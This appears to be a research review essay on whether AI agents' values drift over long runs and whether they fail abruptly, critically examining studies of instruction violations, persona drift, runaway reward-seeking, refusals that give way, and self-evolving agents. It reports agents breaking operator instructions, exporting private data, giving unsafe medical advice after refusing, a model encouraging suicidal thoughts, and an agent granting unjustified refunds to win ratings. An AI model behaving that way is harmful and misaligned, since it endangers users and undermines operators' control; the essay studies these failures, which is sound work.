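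GPT-5 mini changed most when its instruction put efficiency above security. Its violation rate rose to 100 percent by the ninth task. The rise was the same, from 0 to 100 percent, when a model judge counted only explicitly planned violations. Each run put the tasks in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase.

The average could still have risen because each of the ten agents switched once, permanently, at a different point. Saebo and colleagues published the agents' logs, so anyone could check whether this happened. Even a sharp switch in every log wouldn't show whether the agent's priorities had been changing beforehand.

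Most violations favoured security or privacy. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke instructions that conflicted with these values much more readily than instructions that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes did the opposite and exported private data after reading comments favouring this. Without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke the convenience instruction increasingly often, but the judge found none of these violations deliberate, which suggests they were mistakes.

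Whether this counts as value drift is debatable. GPT-5 mini may have given security the same weight from the start, and followed the instruction until the comments gave it enough reason not to. Some comments also appeared to give the agent new facts. One claimed that outside auditors had found a critical privacy violation and that the company now prohibited raw exports. A careful human programmer might stop exporting the data too. The purchasing agent would face the same problem if its files included a note that the emissions certificates were fraudulent.

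### Does drift level off?

A common view is that drift grows without limit, because the model loses information and its errors build on one another. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a level instead. They compare a model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has the same conversation in its context. At each turn t they calculate

Dₜ = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

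where q(y) is the probability that the tested model assigns to a possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability that the reference assigns to it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ.

The difference between the two views is easiest to see in a simplified version of their model:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + c − kDₜ + noise

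Here c is a constant push away from the reference and k is the strength of a restoring force. If k is zero, the divergence grows without limit, by an average of c per turn. If k is between 0 and 2, the divergence settles around c/k, the level at which the two cancel. A reminder of the goal subtracts from the right-hand side, which lowers that level.

Dongre and colleagues tested for drift in two settings. In one, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit) while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shop and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily in either setting. In the customer conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, and a model judge's ratings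 of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

To look for a restoring force, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

A negative b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise toward a level of −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. With reminders, the fitted level fell to 17.6 for this model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

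A negative slope is weak evidence of a force that opposes drift. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed level, independently of the previous turn, the slope b would be −1 because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The fitted slopes without reminders lie between −0.96 and −1.43. A slow upward trend with large random fluctuations would also produce a negative slope. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, too few to rule out slow accumulation over hundreds of turns.

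The measure may also miss the kind of failure that matters most. In Saebo and colleagues' privacy experiment, obeying and breaking the rule differed by a single word in the code, "True" or "False", so a violation might barely change the average divergence over a long program. Divergence can also be large when two models pursue the same goal but phrase things differently. A high but constant divergence may then reflect a difference that was there from the first turn.

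A straight line crosses zero only once, so this model always has a single resting level and can't represent a fold. Levelling off over eight turns therefore doesn't rule out a later break.

### Simulated people who start with the wrong values

A population of agents can end up with values very different from those its designers intended, even if few of the agents change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 1,238 characters based on real participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character has a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to self-expression. The characters talk in pairs about topics such as retirement ages or water limits for farmers, and each has about six conversations. After each conversation, a character stores in its memory a summary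 of what it argued and whether its views shifted.

A model judge rated each character's expressed values on a five-point scale. Under the strict rule, a character counts as faithful only if its statements clearly lean towards its assigned side.

| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Traditional and survival-oriented | Balanced on both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned profiles | – | – | 10.3% | 19.8% |
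| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% at the end | 13.0% at the end |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% at the end | 7.7% at the end |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% at the end | 6.6% at the end |

The low drift rates are compatible with the distorted population because the two are measured from different baselines. Drift is measured from the values a character expresses in its first two conversations, and distortion from the profile the researchers assigned. A character with a balanced profile that argues for traditional, survival-oriented values from the first conversation onward therefore adds to the distortion without drifting. Many characters did this, and their errors didn't cancel out because they leaned the same way. Someone who compared only the intended and final populations might wrongly conclude that the conversations had changed everyone's values.

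Characters with a persuasive style were particularly unfaithful. For GPT-4o, that style multiplied the odds of unfaithfulness by about five. In a smaller test with 82 characters, removing details such as age, religion and occupation from the prompt raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to 71 percent. Drift also rose, to 3.7 percent, but that is only three characters.

The design is poorly suited to finding a sudden change late in a character's history. The judge compares the first two conversations with the full history, which averages six conversations, so the first two make up about a third of it. A character that changed abruptly in its last conversation might not count as drifted. The judge is also unreliable. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human raters was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and another model judge reached only 0.10. The percentages are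 rough estimates, although for all three models, many more characters were unfaithful than drifted.

### Political attitudes after repetitive work

Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, asked whether working conditions can change an agent's political attitudes when nobody raises politics during the work. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times, and the manager told them only that it still didn't meet the requirements.

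The researchers varied three other conditions independently. The manager was respectful or curt. Pay was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or tilted towards a worker operated by a human. Some agents also learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a total that includes three separate runs of the experiment with Claude. Afterwards the agents answered questions about their attitudes and wrote social media posts and opinion pieces.

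In results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), agents given repetitive work sometimes became more doubtful about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. They also passed such attitudes on when asked to write instructions for future agents. Some of the differences appeared in only one of the three models, and neither pay nor treatment had a big effect. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the most distinctive political words in what agents wrote after repetitive work.

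Varying the conditions separately helps to isolate the effect of the work from that of pay or a rude manager. But the repetitive condition combines more rounds, more rejection, vaguer feedback and a longer context. An experiment with six rounds of friendly, specific feedback would help to separate these effects. The main comparison is also between attitudes measured after sessions under different conditions, so it can't show whether views shifted gradually or after one particular rejection.

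The obvious objection is that the model is playing a role. Its training text contains many complaints from people with bad jobs, and a history of pointless revisions makes similar complaints more likely. Hall and Nguyen largely accept this explanation and don't claim that the agents are conscious or hold convictions as humans do. They argue that the effect could still matter if the role influences later work. The purchasing agent could keep writing bitter notes about its manager and still buy all its cardboard from certified mills, so researchers would need to measure what agents do after the repetitive task, such as whether they cut corners or ignore instructions.

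### Measuring the role inside the model

Researchers can partly measure a change of role without relying on what the model writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost, and also as they normally would. They averaged the activations over the responses in each role to get a vector, or list of numbers, then subtracted the average of all the role vectors from the vector for the model's normal behaviour. They call the resulting direction in the model's activations the Assistant Axis.

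The researchers can calculate how far the model's activations lie along this direction at every turn of a conversation. A falling value means the model is moving away from its usual role as a helpful assistant. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities, and stronger pushes often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

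How much the models drifted depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. They stayed close to their normal role when users asked programming or practical questions, but drifted when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own nature. This is encouraging for an agent that orders cardboard, but we can infer little from it about one that handles complaints from distressed customers.

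One of their conversations comes close to the pattern of slow drift followed by serious failure. Llama 3.3 70B spoke with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved away from the assistant end of the axis over several turns, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move along the axis, which they call activation capping, and this mitigated the harmful response in the same conversation. Across their tests, capping reduced harmful or bizarre responses without making the models less capable. Because capping limits the drift directly, these results are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. They don't establish that the failure was sudden, because the harmful reply may have been one more step in a steady decline.

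The axis also measures something narrower than values. A model could play a pirate and still refuse to help with a crime, or remain a polite assistant while entering false certificate numbers. The differences between roles account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations. For the purchasing agent, the engineers would need to record both its position on the axis and the surcharge it accepts, and see whether either changes before the first uncertified order.

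## Do single agents behave well for a long time and then fail abruptly?

Some do, at least in simulations. Agents can do a task well for dozens of steps, then start to fail and rarely recover. There is much less evidence that their priorities gradually changed first. Most of the failures look like an agent losing track of its situation. In published step-by-step logs, the failures often begin less abruptly than they appear to in summaries.

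### Runaway behaviour in simple tasks

The closest match to the claim comes from very simple simulations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold a level steady or balance two goals over 100 steps. At each step the model reads a few numbers, replies with one or two whole numbers and receives a reward. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times on each task.

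| Task | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable stock | Harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly the more the agent takes, and keep the harvest steady | Neither model settled into a steady harvest |
| One target | Keep one bodily level near its target despite random fluctuations | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two such levels near their targets at once | Both models pushed one level far above its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
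| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which pays less the more it has received | Both models tended to put everything into one goal |

The most striking failures occur with two targets. The agent loses reward when a level is too high as well as when it is too low, so eating past the target is a mistake even if the agent is pursuing only one of the targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini ate 15 units at step 31, then raised the amount by five units each step, with a few interruptions, until it ate 325 units at step 99. The level finished 10,978 points above a target of 100.

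Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often this happened. Their February 2026 revision prints extracts from runs that illustrate each kind of failure and links to the complete logs, which include runs without runaway behaviour. In the five printed runs where an agent maximised one goal, the annotations mark the start of the failure at steps 6, 11, 31, 42 and 67. The run that failed at step 31 had already shown intermittent overeating from step 8. The researchers chose these five runs as clear examples, from two tasks and two models, so the runs don't establish when failure typically starts.

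### How abrupt were these failures?

The printed logs make some of the breaks look less sudden. In the run with the onset at step 42, GPT-4o mini was supposed to eat only when a level was too low. The level that later ran away developed as follows, measured from its target:

| Step | Level before | Amount eaten | Random change | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| 39 | +3 | 3 | −5 | +1 |
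| 40 | +1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 41 | −1 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 42 | +1 | 4 | +3 | +8 |
| 43 | +8 | 3 | 0 | +11 |
| 44 | +11 | 4 | −5 | +10 |

The agent was already eating while the level was above its target. From step 38 to step 41 it ate 10 units, and random changes happened to remove 10. At step 42 the random change raised the level instead, and the level jumped. The agent had also eaten above the target at step 4, during the phase the annotation describes as correct. Small deviations carry no penalty, so these early decisions may have done no harm. But the visible break came partly because random changes stopped offsetting what the agent ate, and the amount it ate afterwards rose gradually, to 8 units at step 51 and 10 at step 91.

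In the run with the onset at step 67, the level was already 48 points above the target by step 62, because of either overeating or upward fluctuations. The agent then correctly ate almost nothing for five steps, and the level fell to 31 points above the target. At step 67 the agent began eating 5 units at a time again.

With diminishing returns, the agents had almost no period of good behavior. One GPT-4o mini run began by dividing its 10 units equally, then chose 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10. It reached this extreme by step 6 and was still there at step 100, although its instructions included the hint that balancing the two goals was beneficial. A Claude 3.5 Haiku run without that hint reached the opposite extreme at step 11 and also stayed there. Both runs shifted quickly and steadily toward one goal until it received all the units.

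In the two-target task, the lack of recovery doesn't by itself show a lasting change in behaviour, because the agent can raise a level but can't lower it. After an overshoot of 10,978 points, even a drop of 7 points at every step, the largest in the printed logs, would take more than 1,500 steps to bring the level back. The level would therefore have stayed too high even if the agent had stopped eating at once. The agent in fact kept eating, which is better evidence of a lasting change.

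### Did the agents run out of context?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that their agents didn't simply lose context. The context window was far from full when the failures began, and each message contained the current numbers, so an agent could have done well without remembering earlier steps. The errors also followed patterns. The agents pursued one goal without limit or repeated a short series of numbers, whereas a confused agent might have answered at random.

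This is a good case against a full context window as the cause, but weaker evidence that the agents' priorities changed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may increasingly base its next action on its own recent actions and less on the instructions. A model that has written 15, 20 and 25 may write 30 because 30 comes next in the series. It would then look like an agent that wants as much as possible, even though it had acquired no such goal. They also suggest that models may fall back on "more is better" when uncertain, or have trouble holding two goals at once. They present all three explanations as hypotheses.

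Researchers could narrow this down by taking a run that has already failed, deleting the history and giving the model only the instructions and the current numbers. If it stops eating, the history was sustaining the behaviour. They could also ask it to state the target before each action. An agent that correctly says it is 10,000 points too high and then eats another 300 units would be a more serious case than one that has misunderstood the numbers. Repeating the tasks with current models would also help, since GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small models from 2024.

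In *Vending-Bench*, a much longer simulation, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a vending machine business. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee, and a single run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or became absorbed in side issues, and they rarely recovered. Consistent with the earlier evidence on context, Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context window filled up.

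Some runs ended in profit and others in breakdown, even though the model and its instructions were the same, so events within the runs must have made the difference. Those events seem to have been mistakes about facts. If the purchasing agent mistakenly treats 40 tonnes of cardboard due on Thursday as having arrived on Monday, it may spend three days trying to resolve a problem that doesn't exist, even though its goals still match the company's. A small, constant chance of such a mistake, combined with poor recovery, would produce long profitable periods that end abruptly without any earlier drift. Recovery can also be slow simply because an agent that has wasted money has less left to buy stock.

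*EcoGym* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were still prone to unstable performance over long runs in three simulated economies. No model led in all three. The differences between models were again in competence. In a simulation of freelance work, Gemini 3 Pro kept precise track of the situation and made almost no invalid moves, while Gemini 3 Flash got caught in loops, such as repeatedly looking up the same tasks.

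### When the picture of the world fails first

If an agent fails because it has lost track of the facts, its picture of the world should deteriorate before its actions do. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this in simulations where they could compare the agent's record of the world with the true state after every action. The main simulation is a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. The other two involve finding a way past locked doors and running a series of tools that depend on each other's results. The agent uses one language-model call to choose the next action and another to update a structured list of facts about the world. A third call checks the action but can't change it.

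Song and Cai varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions linked each step to the current state. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16 combinations, with 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each. In the puzzle, every run succeeded with 5 things to track, and none did with 20 or more. A finer scan put the limit at about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama 3 70B. These figures fit poorly with Song and Cai's statement that stronger models reach the limit later, because GPT-4o mini had a higher limit than GPT-4o despite being the smaller version.

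The size of the puzzle stays fixed during a run, so this jump occurs between settings rather than during a run. It is also a failure of competence. A purchasing agent might track 12 mills without trouble but confuse their certificates from the first day if it had 16. It would still apply the company's priorities, but to the wrong facts.

The drop may also be less sharp than their paper's comparison with boiling water suggests. Their main test is whether success falls by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, but the puzzle sizes were 5, 10, 20 and 40. If success started at 100 percent at size 5 and fell by 7 points for each thing added, it would be 65 percent at 10 and zero at 20. That would easily pass the test, although no single addition had a large effect. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because pilot runs had shown a drop of at least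 20 points for both models they tried, which favours an environment with steep declines.

Small errors can produce a steep fall in success just by accumulating, although Song and Cai reason that this would make success fall gradually as tasks got harder. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and any error makes it fail. The chance of success is (1 − e)⁴⁰, where e is the chance of an error at each step. It is 82 percent when e is 0.5 percent, 45 percent when e is 2 percent and 13 percent when e is 5 percent. If e rises smoothly with the number of things to track, success can collapse over a narrow range without any critical point. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only as a practical label for the pattern on their grid of settings.

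Their measurements within runs are more relevant to whether agents fail abruptly over time. They counted an agent's picture of the world as failed when its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, fell below one half. In runs that failed near the limit, the agent's picture failed before its first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of cases, across all three simulations and two models. In most of the remaining cases, both happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the puzzle, average agreement was 84 percent three steps before the first invalid action, then 68, 51 and 39 percent at the action itself.

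So an agent's list of facts can become less accurate while its behaviour still looks valid. Two steps is very little warning, though, and the average may hide sharper drops in individual runs. Song and Cai could test whether the faulty list causes the invalid action by replacing it with the true facts as soon as agreement between the two starts to fall. If most of those runs then succeed, the faulty list was the cause.

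### One mistake or many small ones?

A long run can fail because of a single mistake or because small deviations add up. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared the two explanations using records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved programs such as calendars, email and online shops, and took about 20 rounds of tool use on average. In 515 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Comparing those attempts holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

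For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, counting only runs by models from other developers or model families. The score for a run is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

where T is the set of tools the run used and C is the usual set. The score is the number of tools the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a task usually needs eight tools and an agent uses those eight plus one other, it scores 8/9, or 0.89.

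Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, in the 488 combinations where Lee could calculate the score. That difference is smaller than the effect of one extra tool in the example, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Successful and failed runs did not differ measurably after 10, 25 or 50 percent of the run, but a difference appeared at 75 percent and was clear by the end. The first tool call didn't predict the outcome either, since runs that opened with a less common choice succeeded 51 percent of the time.

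Lee concludes that agents drift gradually away from the usual solution. The results are evidence against one decisive mistake at the start, but they don't rule out an abrupt mistake later. If each failed run went wrong at a single point somewhere in its second half, and the agent then tried a series of unusual tools to repair the damage, the average difference would also appear late and grow. The score is also less sensitive early in a run because the agent has used few tools by then. Plotting the scores of individual failed runs would show whether they decline steadily or drop at one point.

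Lee also found that a call to an unusual tool is 22.7 percentage points more likely after another unusual call than after a usual one. Such feedback could in theory produce a sudden break, but at this strength it fades too quickly to trap an agent in a bad pattern. If 20 percent of calls were unusual after a usual call, and 42.7 percent after an unusual one, about 26 percent of calls would be unusual in the long run, compared with 20 percent without the feedback. The effect of one unusual call would shrink to 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three. The feedback was stronger in runs that eventually failed, although an earlier error that needed several unusual calls to repair would produce the same pattern.

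Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on which explanation is right. As with the puzzle, though, the score measures how an agent goes about a task, so a purchasing agent could follow the usual sequence of looking up the offers, checking the budget and placing the order, and still buy from an uncertified mill.

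### Refusals that give way

A refusal that later breaks is closer to a change in priorities, because the agent first put safety above the request. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested how long such refusals last. They wrote 500 conversations in which a user describes a serious medical problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The user then pursues the same plan in two fixed follow-up questions with different wording, for instance by asking what clinicians normally use. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 500 conversations.

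GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the first response as safe in 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations. In 1,789 of these, or 61.4 percent, the tested model later gave advice that would help the user carry out the plan. The rate ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two doctors checked 400 conversations and agreed with the judge on 94.3 percent of the responses. In that sample the judge found a failure rate of 54.7 percent and the doctors found 60.1 percent, so the 61.4 percent figure is more likely too low than too high.

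The timing doesn't fit a long, slow decline. Of the 2,915 conversations, 1,565 (54 percent) failed at the first follow-up, but only 224 of the remaining 1,350 (17 percent) failed at the second. If pressure had been building up, the failure rate should have risen. The drop doesn't show that individual conversations became safer, because the weakest refusals had already failed and the second question was worded differently. Three turns are also too few to reveal a decline that takes hundreds of turns.

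Many failures weren't lasting either. Of the 2,521 conversations with unsafe advice at the first follow-up, including some that had been unsafe from the start, 495 had a safe response at the second. An agent that had entered a stable bad state would be unlikely to leave it one question later. The recovery may still come too late for the user, who has already seen the unsafe advice.

Failure rates varied widely with the follow-up question. Among conversations that began safely, 80 percent failed when the user next asked what other people do, 76 percent after a question framed as educational, and 22 percent after a question about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. This looks more like a reaction to a particular question than the result of accumulated change. Jamil and Schmitt note that the conversations also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A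 useful control would be to put the educational question in the first message, together with the plan to self-treat. If models fail just as often there, the earlier refusal has little influence on what follows.

It is also unclear whether the models' values or their competence failed. They may have given less weight to safety when the question sounded harmless, or they may have stopped connecting the question with the plan the user announced two messages earlier. Jamil and Schmitt consider the results consistent with later replies taking too little account of that plan, but they don't identify a mechanism. Repeating the plan just before the follow-up question would help distinguish these explanations, as restoring a lost rule would for the purchasing agent.

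*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave, describes an agent that refused repeatedly before it complied. A small, constant chance of complying with each request could produce this record, even if the earlier requests had no effect. If they did make the agent more likely to comply, copies started from its state after many refusals should comply more often than fresh copies. A single case also can't show how common such failures are. Neither can the incidents with long-running models that OpenAI described in July 2026, unless the number of comparable runs without an incident is known.

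## What happens when agents learn from their own rewards and memories?

Agents that learn from their own experience often become less safe, even when every task they learn from is harmless. In several experiments the decline starts immediately and is steepest early on, unlike a slow drift that ends in sudden failure. One simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then collapsed, but judging from its logs, the cause was a single rewarded mistake.

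### The feedback loop

Suppose the company scores each of the purchasing agent's orders for price and punctuality, and the software saves the scores in notes that the agent sees before its next order. If an uncertified mill scored 9 out of 10 and certified mills usually score 6, the agent becomes more likely to choose the uncertified mill again. If that order also scores well, the software adds another favourable note about the mill.

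The score doesn't depend on certificates, so nothing in the loop corrects a violation. But the loop can't reward a violation before the agent commits one. Until then, all the agent's notes describe certified orders, which makes further certified orders more likely. A single chance violation could therefore end a long period of good behaviour with no gradual change beforehand.

### A mathematics agent that gives up its tool

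Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that a loop in which an agent learns from its own rewards and memories can push it through a phase transition, after which the environment's rewards, rather than the agent's training, govern its behaviour.

One experiment used an agent that solves mathematics problems. For each problem, the agent either writes and runs Python code, which deducts 0.7 points, or reasons without code, which deducts 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earns 1.2 points, so the agent nets 1.0 without code and 0.5 with it. In each test, the agent first solves between zero and five easy problems, and its choices and scores stay in the context. It then gets one of 157 hard problems, for which code is often necessary. The model's weights don't change during the test.

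Beforehand, the researchers had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code. They trained one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces the ones that score best within the group. Here, answers scored higher for being correct and for using code.

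| Easy problems solved first | Code use, GPT-4.1-mini | Code use, Qwen3-4B | Code use, Qwen3-4B with DPO | Code use, Qwen3-4B with GRPO | Correct answers, Qwen3-4B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 52.2% |
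| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 45.2% |

All four models used code less after easy problems, but the figures don't show a tipping point. Han and colleagues write that the Qwen models dropped most sharply between rounds 2 and 3. But in their table, the largest drop is between rounds 0 and 1 for the GRPO version and between rounds 1 and 2 for the other two Qwen models.

The GRPO version's code use declines smoothly, and the data fit a constant proportional loss with each easy problem. If it had lost 21.4 percent of its remaining code use each time, the values after the first would be 45.0, 35.4, 27.8, 21.9 and 17.2 percent. The measured values are all within 4 points of these. With 157 problems, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/157) is about 4 points when p is 50 percent and 3 points when p is 17 percent.

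The average may hide a switch on each problem, with the model using code up to some number of easy problems and never after that. But a choice between two options always changes abruptly, so this wouldn't establish feedback either. A better test would follow the easy problems with a series of hard ones that reward code. If the model kept avoiding code, that would suggest hysteresis.

Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on the size of its reward, which Han and colleagues report inconsistently. Their main text sets the reward for a hard problem at 5.0 points, but the prompt in their appendix offers 1.2 for any correct answer and instructs the agent to maximise its reward. Using code deducts 0.5 points more than unaided reasoning does. Code therefore increases the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points at a reward of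 1.2, or by more than 10 at a reward of 5.0.

With a reward of 5.0 points, the GRPO version's average net reward on hard problems falls from 2.47 with no easy problems beforehand to 1.97 after five easy ones. With a reward of 1.2 points, it rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26. If the agent saw the printed prompt, it may have served its stated goal by giving up code, even though it solved fewer problems.

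### Eight agents and a shared pool

Han and colleagues also let agents learn from one another's results. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of a game in which each decided whether to invest in a shared pool. If enough of them invested, everyone's capital grew, typically by 20 percent. If too few did, the investors lost 20 percent and the others kept what they had. After each round, all eight saw everyone's choices and the outcome. The researchers call investing "collusion" and trained two versions of the model to avoid it.

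When success required four investors, 76.8 percent of the untrained agents initially invested, compared with 57.1 percent of those trained with DPO and 35.7 percent of those trained with GRPO. These percentages are consistent with 56 decisions, eight in each of seven games. Over the rounds, investing became more common when the threshold was two or four, but rarer when it was six or eight, often falling close to zero. In one game with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, the number of investors rose from five to seven and then to eight.

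The threshold strongly affects whether the first round succeeds. If each of the eight agents independently invests with a probability of 35.7 percent, the first round succeeds in 84 percent of games with a threshold of two, 31 percent with four, and 3 percent with six. The same initial inclination to invest therefore leads to early success at some thresholds and early failure at others, and the agents then respond to what they have seen. This jump is between games with different thresholds, and the three rounds within each game are too few to reveal a slow build-up.

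"Collusion" is also a misleading name for this choice, because agents are prompted to maximise their capital and a successful pool benefits everyone, including those who didn't invest. The experiment tests whether experience can override a trained habit, which is a narrower question than whether agents become harmful.

A third experiment, on bargaining, comes closer to showing a late failure. Two groups of agents negotiated a value, such as a city's night-time noise limit, for six rounds. One group had to raise the value and the other had to lower it, and any proposal that didn't move in the assigned direction counted as a violation. The GPT models mostly kept to their roles at first, but their violations often rose faster from about the third round. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, most of the increase came right after the first round. These results are averages over 87 scenarios, so individual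 agents may have abandoned their roles at other times. The rules also reward proposals close to the final value, so conceding can be sensible for an outnumbered agent.

### Harmless memories and weaker refusals

Learning from its own experience can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if it is never rewarded for a violation. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models learn from harmless web and household tasks. The agents stored lessons from these tasks and retrieved them when they faced harmful requests. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than they had before learning.

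In one web test, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful requests before learning and 51 percent afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17 to 22 percent. The longer prompt doesn't explain these increases. When the researchers replaced the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38 percent for GPT-4o and 17 percent for Claude. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, and few gave the agent a reason to stop. When the agents also stored refusals, they resisted harmful requests better but refused more harmless ones.

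Zhao and colleagues tested the household agents every 20 steps. Harmful compliance rose sharply at first and then levelled off, but safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Compliance may have levelled off partly because the agents retrieved only three lessons at a time, so a larger store didn't put more of them in the prompt. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe.

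Measuring such a trend requires a fixed test, because the tasks may change over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,867 emails from an Enron mailbox, covering the months leading up to the company's collapse. An email agent with memory produced a growing total of violations, but so did one without memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

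To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of the agents' memory after different numbers of interactions and tested each copy with the same questions. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from the stored material. Violations caused by memory still tended to increase as the memory grew. Shuffling the order of past interactions made little difference, so the increase came mainly from what the agents had stored.

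Many of these violations look like failures of competence. In one example, a summary of two colleagues' severance payments (£15,000 and £25,000) led an agent to promise a third employee £20,000. The agent had mixed up what applied to whom, and nothing suggests that it had come to care less about honesty.

### A collapse after one refund

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the closest match to a sudden failure. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour, whether through its weights, memory, tools or workflow. For most of these routes, they compared agents before and after learning. For example, a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4 percent of requests for malicious code at the start and 54.4 percent after three rounds of storing strategies from ordinary programming tasks.

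The researchers followed one agent more closely. It used Qwen2.5-72B, handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds and stored its actions along with customers' ratings. Every 10 rounds, they gave it the same kind of check, with 10 test queries. Its safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

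The change was sudden, but its reported cause is a single event. Nothing in the results suggests that the agent's priorities had been shifting during the first 50 rounds. The test could easily have missed a small shift, though, because an agent with a constant 20 percent chance of an unsafe answer would give none in 11 percent of such tests and four or more in 12 percent.

Shao and colleagues could test whether the earlier rounds mattered by inserting the same refund and rating at different points in copies of the agent. If the copies collapse as readily after a refund at round 5 as at round 55, the first 50 rounds contributed nothing. If they collapse only when the refund comes late, the earlier rounds made them more susceptible. They could also restart the agent from round 50 and delete the refund from its memory. If the loop causes the collapse, these copies should stay safe until another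 unjustified refund earns a high rating.

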